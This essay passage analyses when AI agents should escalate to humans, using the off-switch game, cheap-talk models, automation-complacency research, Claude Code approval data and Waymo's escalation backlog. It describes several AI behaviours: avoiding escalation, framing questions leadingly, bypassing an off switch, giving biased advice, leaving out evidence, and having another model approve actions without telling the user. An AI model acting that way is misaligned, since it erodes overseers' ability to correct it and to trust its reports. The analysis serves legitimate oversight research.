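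Finally, the system must not try to avoid asking. In the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, candidate policies gain weight only by agreeing with the mentor, and a separate rule decides when to ask, so nothing rewards the system for asking less. If a language model is trained to finish tasks and decides for itself when to ask, it may go ahead without asking, as the models in HiL-Bench often did. The effect is then the same as if it had asked and nobody had answered.

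Moving the decision to separate software helps only if that software has an accurate description of the case. A system trained to finish quickly might ask leading questions that make a customer's crack sound like one the technician has already approved. The similarity check should therefore use the customer's own words and photographs, not the system's summary of them.

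## The person who receives the escalation

The learning guarantees assume that the system asks whenever its rule requires it and that the answer is useful. But a capable system that chooses when to ask may do better by acting alone, and the person it asks may approve whatever it proposes.

### When a system has reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a system whose only goal is to satisfy one person's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. The system can take a given action immediately without consulting her, drop it for a payoff of 0, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the system off. Switching the system off has the same effect as rejecting the action, so the model also describes an ordinary escalation.

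Suppose the action is worth +2 to her with a probability of 0.8 and −3 with a probability of 0.2. If the system acts at once, the expected payoff is 1.6 − 0.6, or 1.0. If it waits and she makes the wrong choice at a rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad, the expected payoff is

$$0.8\times 2\,(1-e)-0.2\times 3\,e=1.6-2.2e$$

Deferring therefore yields more than acting alone only if $e$ is below about 0.27. It yields 1.38 at an error rate of 10% and 0.94 at 30%.

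Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the system never does worse by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and that it does better if it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, because the person's choice gives the system free information about whether the action is good. If she chose at random, her choice would give the system no information, and the system would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

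The more confident the system is, the lower her error rate must be for deferring to be worthwhile. If the system assigns a 99% probability, rather than 80%, to the action being good, it should defer only if her error rate is below about 1.5%. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so nobody should give the toddler an off switch.

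People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To include this, the paper assumes that the person allows an action worth $u$ with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-u/\beta}}$$

where the $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more erratic decisions. In the example, a person with a β of 1 stops 12% of the good actions and allows 5% of the bad ones, so deferring to her yields 1.38. With a β of 3 she stops 34% of the good ones and allows 27% of the bad ones. Deferring then yields only 0.90, and the system should act alone.

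Designers could give the system more reason to defer by making it less sure of itself, but a system that exaggerates its uncertainty produces less value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the system can choose from, which is an argument for keeping the action set small.

The result also depends on the system having the right goal. Suppose the system gains an extra $g$ whenever the action goes ahead, perhaps because its developers trained it on satisfaction scores. Acting alone is then worth $1+g$ to the system, and deferring to a person who never errs is worth $1.6+0.8g$. The system defers only if $g$ is below 3, because at 3 the bad outcome is no longer a net loss to it.

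Later papers changed how the model treats people who make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated the model as a game of incomplete information. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), that version implausibly assumes that an irrational person tries to get the worst result for herself. In the example, such a person would err 100% of the time, and deferring to her would yield −0.6.

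### When the system sees more than the person

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters, but in the refund design the system usually has more information than the employee does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where each party sees only part of the situation. It assumes that both want the same result and that the person reasons perfectly.

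In the paper's main example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the program for deleting the files is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
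| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, because she can then infer from being asked that the program is modern. This plan raises the expected payoff to 1.75, the best available to them.

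Garber and colleagues also prove two general results: the system can always defer without loss if the person has all the information the system has, and it never needs to defer if it has all the information the person has.

Open perception moves the refund system towards the second case. In the headphones example, the employee was worth asking because she might know that the courier had just caught a thief at its depot. If the system could also read the courier's theft reports, it would make better decisions but have less reason to consult her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the related danger that a system with other ways to learn what people want might bypass the off switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

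The shop can't reliably fix this by hiding records from the system or telling the employee more. One variant of the file example has three versions of the operating system. If the woman sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask every time. If she sees the whole number, the best expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant should now run one of the two types of program without asking. Garber and colleagues construct other cases in which a system should ask less after losing information, or after gaining the ability to send one more message.

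A system can always defer without loss if it can send the person everything it has observed. In the shop, a complete file would be enough, but the model does not account for the time she would need to read a long customer history.

In the model, less deference does no harm because both parties want the same thing and get more of it. Garber and colleagues worry that the payoffs may leave out something the person cares about. They also don't know how often situations like those in their examples arise in practice.

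The theory describes what a system would choose, but the shop can remove some of those choices. If the payment software rejects refunds above $100, that limit holds whether or not the system has an incentive to ask. The incentive to defer matters for refunds below the limit, where the system may be the only one to have detected something odd. The shop can keep some protection there by having separate software count empty-box claims.

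### Advice from a biased system

The employee who receives a case depends on the system's description of it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from a better-informed adviser whose preferences differ from hers, if she can't check what the adviser says.

In the standard refund case, a claim is equally likely to deserve any amount from $0 to $100, and the system's objective favors paying $20 more than the claim deserves. Suppose the employee now sets the refund, and the system only reports to her what the claim deserves. If she believed its figures, it would add $20 to each. She knows this, so she can't trust an exact figure, and only vaguer messages are credible.

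With a bias of $20, the system can credibly send at most two different messages: that the claim deserves less than $10, in which case she pays $5, or that it deserves more, in which case she pays $55. The system has no reason to lie, because when a claim deserves exactly $10, the system's preferred payment is $30, which is equally far from $5 and $55. If the bias is $25 or more, she learns nothing from any message.

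The table compares this arrangement with those from the delegation model.

| Who decides | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The system, with a cap of $80 | 0.0293 | $17 |
| The system, with no cap | 0.0400 | $20 |
| The employee, with the system's unchecked advice | 0.0608 | $25 |
| The employee, with no information | 0.0833 | $29 |

An employee who can't check the system's advice makes worse decisions than the biased system would make alone. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that, in this setting, this holds for every bias small enough for the advice to be informative. The shop therefore gains nothing from having the employee decide unless she has her own information or can verify the system's.

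A real handover file contains records that the person receiving the escalation can open, so she may catch an outright lie by checking them. The system could still mislead her by leaving some records out. If she knows what every file should contain, she can treat a missing delivery record as a warning. A shop can make omissions easier to spot by having separate software fill in a standard form from the original records, so that the system adds its assessment but doesn't select the evidence.

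### Formal and real authority

In a 1997 paper, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows too little to judge a proposal will usually accept her subordinate's recommendation if their interests are close enough, and the subordinate then has real authority.

Suppose the employee investigates one in five escalated claims well enough to form her own view and follows the system's recommendation on the rest. She has formal authority over all the claims, but the system has real authority over four in five of them. Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate gains real authority when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Someone who answers escalations all day often faces both conditions.

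They also found a benefit in giving up some control, since a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good proposals. It is unclear whether this applies to an AI system, though it might if developers rewarded the system only for proposals that people accept.

The system can also influence the person's decision by choosing which options to offer. The engineer in Liang and colleagues' example received two buttons, one for each configuration file. If the right answer had been to leave both files alone, he would have had to think of that himself.

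*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that the developer of a commercial model partly determines which options the model will ever recommend. A company that uses the model can change its instructions, but not the values it acquired in training. Park uses the term "behavioural feasible set" for the range of recommendations the company can still get from the model.

Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor the levels or stop and find the source. Each model answered 50 times without further context, and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a statement that the company is close to bankruptcy. The table shows how often a model that initially favored the cautious option switched to the other under pressure.

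| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favored caution | Cases in which pressure changed its majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before its final training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after its final training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

Park concludes that training narrows what a model can recommend, and that better prompts can't fully reverse this. The experiment shows that the trained models' recommendations were harder to change, but it doesn't show that they couldn't be changed. The added sentences contained no new information about the contamination, so a good adviser might have repeated its answer too. The commercial models were also small, and their developers have since released better ones.

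In a second experiment, closer to the refund problem, Park asked both versions of Llama to rank the interests of five groups in eight business decisions. Before the final training, the model ranked shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it ranked shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. A shop that buys a model may therefore get a bias towards customers without choosing it.

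If such a model also writes the list of options, the list may rarely include refusing a refund. The shop can avoid this by showing the employee the same three choices for every claim: pay, refuse or ask for more evidence. It could also hide the recommendation until she has made a first judgment, though this would take more of her time.

### How carefully people check

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on people who supervise machines, much of it done in simulated cockpits and control rooms. They found that people monitor an automated system less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. People also miss problems that a decision aid fails to point out, and follow its advice even when that advice is wrong. Both experts and beginners do these things, and neither practice nor instructions reliably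 prevent them.

Recent data on coding agents fit this account. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

The same announcement describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and at some point replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

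Such error rates weaken the case for deferring in the off-switch example. Suppose a reviewer stops 3% of good actions (the share of all requests that Claude Code's users reject) and catches 17% of bad ones. Deferring to her yields 1.05, barely more than the 1.0 from acting alone. If she catches only 5% of bad actions, deferring yields 0.98, so a system with the right goal would do better not to ask, even if reviewing took her no time.

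Auto mode, which replaces most of these requests with an automatic classifier, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The company also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, so the 89% doesn't show how well it distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones.

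The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. This suggests that people engage more when the agent asks what they want done than when it asks permission to run the next step, although the two rates don't directly measure care, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. A refund system might get better answers by escalating a few well-prepared cases than by sending a stream of small requests.

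As people gain experience with an agent, they let it run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more. The Decoder reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of the agent's work steps. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. They may also have become complacent, and the rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out because it doesn't show that users catch a larger share of the mistakes.

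*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of turns, much less often than the Anthropic study had indicated. Users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts. Many of these objections came after the agent had acted. A late objection can be enough in programming, because programmers can usually restore the old code, but a shop may be unable to recover a refund that an agent has already issued.

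Sometimes no person sees the request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the setting "Needs approval" switched on, Claude sometimes let another language model approve an action without telling the user, in one case the creation of an email draft. ChatGPT's automatic checks, by contrast, blocked an email that the user had called safe. An automatic reviewer may well be more accurate than a tired person, as the Anthropic experiment suggests, but users who believe they are approving every action should know when they aren't.

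### Many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several of the taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

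Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person before they cross. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights. So many requests arrived at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and directed the cars to pull over.

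Calculations of how many agents one person can support usually treat requests as independent. Here a single event caused many cars to send requests at once. Suppose 10 operators can each answer 30 requests an hour, and the cars together normally send 200 an hour. If a power cut raises this to 900 an hour for two hours, 1,200 requests are still waiting when the two hours end, and the last car in the queue waits four hours for its answer. With twice as many operators, it would still wait an hour.

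The cars also had no harmless way to wait for an answer, because a car stopped in the middle of a street obstructs traffic.

Waymo decided to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send to staff. It had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. It is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, which in effect widens the range of decisions they can make alone. Waymo doesn't say how often staff corrected a car after a request, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the checks provided.

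A shop could face the same problem if a courier's warehouse burned down and 5,000 customers reported missing parcels. At 10 minutes each, those claims would take one employee more than 100 working days. She could instead make one decision about the fire, and the system could apply it to every parcel that was in the warehouse according to the courier's records. The system would have to group claims by cause before sending them to her.

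### Laws that require human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidelines that rely on people to supervise algorithms. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition for some important decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews those decisions.

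Green concludes that, according to most research, people can't reliably do the supervising that these policies expect of them. The policies also do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and by letting agencies and suppliers blame its mistakes on the low-ranking official who was supposed to catch them.

Green wants governments to keep human oversight rather than let algorithms decide alone. But an agency would first have to justify in writing why it needs the algorithm and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. Green's examples, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, matter far more than a refund, but a shop that promises its customers human review could also be giving them false confidence.

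Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with part of this problem. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
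- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

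These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund system would probably not count as high-risk.

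Article 14 requires that overseers be able to step in, but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Making them aware of over-reliance may also achieve little, if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent it. An organization can measure the catch rate by occasionally adding a test case with a known answer, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures their staff check. A shop that added one false claim a day would have about 20 results after a month. If the employee caught 18 of them, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the shop would need several months of tests to get a precise figure.
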